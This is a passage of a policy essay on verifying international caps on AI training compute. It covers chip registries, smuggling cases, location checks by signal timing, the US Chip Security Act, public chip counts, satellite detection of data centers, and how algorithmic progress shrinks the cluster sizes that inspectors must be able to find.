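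A meter that reported only total operations would help less than compute accounting, even if it were perfectly accurate. For the cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40%, it would replace the attributed count of 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the true figure of 3.1 × 10²⁵. That is still about three times a cap of 10²⁵, and the meter would not show how the operations were divided among training runs. The receipts that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would show this, but the owner would again have to trust a device that handles its secrets.

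## Accelerators missing from the count

Seals, spot checks and on-chip meters work only on accelerators that inspectors know about. Suppose a country declares 100,000 H100s and inspectors confirm every one, but the country breaks the agreement by running another 10,000 in an undeclared building. At half utilization, the hidden chips would reach the strictest proposed cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, in a little over two days.

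Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding the chips that are already outside those sites. They argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories, where a complete registry would have to begin.

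### From the factory to the rack

Accelerators are easiest to count where they are made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could track every new chip from the factory onward and halt production if tracking failed. They consider a secret factory for such chips infeasible for now.

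A registry would need an entry at each step. (The steps below come from existing proposals and from accounts of how Nvidia sells its chips. The last column mixes methods that smugglers have allegedly used with others that are merely possible.)

| Step | What the registry records | How a chip could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Working and defective chips from each batch | The factory reports good chips as defective |
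| Packaging | Serial number, cryptographic identity, memory used | Workers package chips off the books |
| Server assembly | Which chips are in which server | Someone swaps chips between servers |
| Sale and resale | Every seller, buyer and destination | A shell company buys for somebody else |
| Installation | Site, rack position and links | A replica stands in for the real server |
| Removal | Repair, resale or certified destruction | The owner keeps "scrapped" chips |

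The defect rate is the main number to check at the factory. A factory that makes a million accelerators a year could hide 10,000 by overstating its defect rate by one percentage point. Memory sales would provide an independent check, because each type of accelerator needs a fixed amount of memory and only a few companies supply it.

Tracking gets much harder once chips are sold. Nvidia sells to data center owners, server makers and a few large distributors, and the distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald do not think anyone could follow every chip through this network. They would trace a random sample through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. Forged papers could defeat these checks, so they expect the method to work only against fairly unsophisticated smugglers. Existing US export records are a poor substitute for a registry because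 they show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has today.

The smuggling cases in US courts concern chips that were diverted after leaving the factory. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in November 2025 prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In the Super Micro case, replica servers hid the fact that real ones were missing at the installation step.

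The number of chips that have disappeared this way is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, equivalent to only a few hundred H100s. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed, enough for over 100,000 H100s. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has counted all its chips there. The US government nonetheless put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

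Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended a contract for 68 megawatts of data center capacity. A data center that large cannot be hidden from satellites, and investigators knew where it was, but they still had to find out which chips were inside and who was using them.

### Checking where a chip is

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key built into the hardware. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so an answer that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge is sent came from at most 1,000 km away. The owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. A few servers in different places can narrow down where the chip is.

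Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. Its security depends on keeping the key secret, because someone who extracts it could respond from a computer in Singapore while the chip runs in China. The method also fails for chips in transit or in storage. A chip that stops responding may be broken, unplugged or stolen, so a registry would need a deadline after which inspectors check in person.

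Under a training cap, this kind of check is more useful for national totals than for clusters, because it can show that a chip is probably still in Malaysia but not which other chips it is connected to.

Nvidia already offers a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to Nvidia. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 accelerators, roughly half a percent of the world's stock, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

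The tool's protection against tampering also depends on the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool supports three generations of chips but can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only for the newer two. The H100 and H200 belong to the oldest generation, so checking them depends much more on software that the owner controls. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations during government audits.

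### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require some form of chip tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said company representatives had told him they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

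The committee's version is weaker than the word "tracking" suggests. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips, and could choose among inspections, company statements and location signals. ZDNet Korea reports that existing business practices could qualify as a mechanism and that the department could waive some of the rules. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, since an owner who knows the inspection date can return chips to the site beforehand.

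In early December 2026 the bill had not yet become law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century, so a bill attached to it is likely to pass.

Even a strict version of the act would cover only some of the chips that a training cap has to count, because it applies only to chips that leave the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and much of that is presumably in the United States. The act also would not cover chips that Huawei makes in China.

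### What public records can trace

Epoch AI's data give a rough idea of how complete a count could be without anyone's cooperation. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the totals in the data come from financial reports, company disclosures, analysts and news coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten used the data to see how many chips public information can account for.

| | Millions of chips | Share of total |
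|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | 78% |
| At a site that Epoch AI has identified | about 3 | 15% |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world total, so the total is about 20 million.

The 15% understates what a determined search could find, because Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Its coverage is also uneven. Epoch AI estimates that its earlier dataset of AI clusters, from early 2025, included only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. An agreement between the United States and China would depend most on the chips in China, which outsiders know the least about.

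Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace to a company, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. I think this limit is too optimistic, because knowing which company bought a chip does not show where the chip is, and a government planning to cheat could take chips from companies whose purchases are public.

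### Finding a building from outside

Without a paper trail, investigators have to look for the building. Almost all of the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
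| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out, because 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

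The estimate that data centers can be detected down to about 10 megawatts relies on a single study, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Its classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

Electricity records could help find uncounted accelerators, because a data center draws nearly constant power. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the utility has to cooperate. An owner who generates power on site leaves no such record. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which would have electricity and cooling water at hand.

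These estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They base this judgment on limited evidence and say that active concealment needs more research.

Insiders may be more useful than satellites for finding a well-hidden site. A US bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Similar rewards could help find undeclared data centers, although a smaller site has fewer employees who might talk. Rewards would help much less where the government runs the site, because a whistleblower would probably have to leave the country to collect.

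### What a hidden site could train

The next table converts hidden sites into training compute, at half utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. The three caps span the range of the proposals.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
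| 100,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, enforcement can rely mostly on satellites to find unregistered sites. A site small enough for them to miss would need more than six years to complete an illegal run, and only a very well-concealed site could finish one within a year. Under a cap of 10²⁴, even 1,000 H100s in an ordinary commercial building could break the limit about 16 times a year. No external search can enforce that cap, so enforcement depends on a nearly complete registry.

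More efficient chips also make the detection limit less useful, because the limit depends on heat and power rather than computing capacity. A 10-megawatt site filled with B200s, for example, has roughly 60% more capacity than one filled with H100s but looks the same from above.

### Why deep cuts magnify a small error

Some proposals go further than capping training runs and would have both countries destroy a large part of their accelerators. Destruction is easy to verify, but it makes errors in the initial count matter more. Suppose a country hides five chips for every 100 it declares:

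| Share of declared chips destroyed | Chips that should remain | Chips that do remain | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 105 | 5% |
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| 99% | 1 | 6 | 500% |

Every row has the same five hidden chips. With no cuts they are a minor discrepancy, but after a 90% cut they give the cheater one and a half times the computing power of an honest rival. A deal to destroy 90% of all chips therefore needs a much more accurate count than a deal to destroy half.

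Some supporters of mutual destruction think intelligence agencies could estimate the other side's stock to within 5%, partly because nobody is likely to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records would exist. The evidence so far is less encouraging, since Bloomberg and the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production that differ by 50%. If the higher figure is 50% above the lower, then for every 100,000 chips in the lower estimate, another 50,000 may or may not exist. If those 50,000 were Ascend 910Cs, they would amount to about 38,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

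China might distrust American production figures just as much. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how two rivals would check each other's registries. Each side would probably need access to the other's factories, or at least to the sales records of the companies that supply the memory.

### The 98.5% in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* assumes a much better count, with the United States and China tracking 98.5% of chips through audited sites, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). This assumes competent enforcement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario where America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves as they naturally would, including trying to thwart it.

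*Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the same group, estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal and did it well, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. The post says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that considerable uncertainty remains.

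At today's total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, a missing 1.5% would be about 300,000, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 11 weeks at half utilization. Total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. If that continues, the same 1.5% would be over 3 million in two years.

The AI Futures Project can tolerate this because its plan does not rely on capping compute. It argues that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects, so it would restrict research on better algorithms while letting the legal stock of chips keep growing. A hidden cluster of 100,000 accelerators gives little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of legal ones. If governments instead dismantled most of the supply, the same cluster could be one of the most powerful in the world.

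A training cap is somewhere in between. Owners keep their legal chips but can't combine them into one large run. A secret project therefore needs to match only the cap, not the whole legal industry, so 98.5% is probably not enough.

Critics of the scenario mostly focus on issues other than uncounted accelerators. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has detailed rules for making compute visible but no procedure for deciding what to prohibit, and that China may not fall far enough behind to want such an invasive agreement. In a reply, the project concedes that the argument for China's participation would be much weaker if China caught up. A government that joins reluctantly has more reason to keep a reserve of accelerators out of the count.

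If diversion begins about a year before a deal, sales and shipping records from before that point are the most trustworthy evidence of how many chips exist. A chip registry is therefore worth starting before anyone agrees on a cap. Export tracking could supply part of it, even though Congress wants the tracking for another purpose.

### A cap that has to keep falling

All of this becomes harder as algorithms improve. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so the cap has to fall at the same rate to keep its original effect, and inspectors then have to find smaller clusters.

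Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in one year takes about 63,000 H100s at half utilization, well above the smallest cluster that satellites can find. The next table shows how long it would take until a much smaller cluster could train an equally capable model. The middle row assumes that the compute required falls threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That rate is uncertain, so the other rows assume slower and faster progress.

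| Yearly reduction in compute needed | 10,000 H100s suffice after | 1,000 suffice after | 100 suffice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 years | 6.0 years | 9.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.7 years | 3.8 years | 5.9 years |
| 10 times | 0.8 years | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |

At the middle rate, satellites can serve as a backup to the count for less than two years, even under the loosest cap. After four years, the cluster would look like a hospital in satellite images. An owner who trained for two years instead of one could use half as many chips, so both changes would happen sooner. Clusters that can reach the caps of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ in a year are already too small to detect, since they need only 63 and 630 H100s.

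Two choices could delay this. One is to start with a lower estimate of what is dangerous and accept relying almost entirely on the registry. The other is to slow algorithmic research, as both Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project propose. According to its summary, *Plan A* assumes ten years before untrackable compute becomes feasible. If algorithms continued to improve threefold each year, a training run that needed 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 1.7 × 10²² ten years later, roughly what one H100 can do in a year. The assumption therefore depends heavily on the research restrictions working.

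Some readers doubt that they would. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argues that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that only restrictions on publishing could prevent this. The project replies that such restrictions would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter thinks the breakthrough is unlikely, claiming that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but doesn't explain how they arrived at that figure.

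If progress does depend that heavily on compute, a cap would slow some of the research that undermines it, because developers could not test new methods at the largest scale. They could still run many experiments below the limit, and a fixed count of their hardware would not discourage those experiments.

More kinds of hardware also matter as the compute needed for an illegal run falls. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that combining hundreds of small chips to replace one H100 is uneconomic because of their memory and communication delays. That is a good reason to leave small chips out of a registry while an illegal run takes tens of thousands of H100s, but a much weaker one when a run takes a hundred, because a government that wants to cheat may not care about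 the cost.
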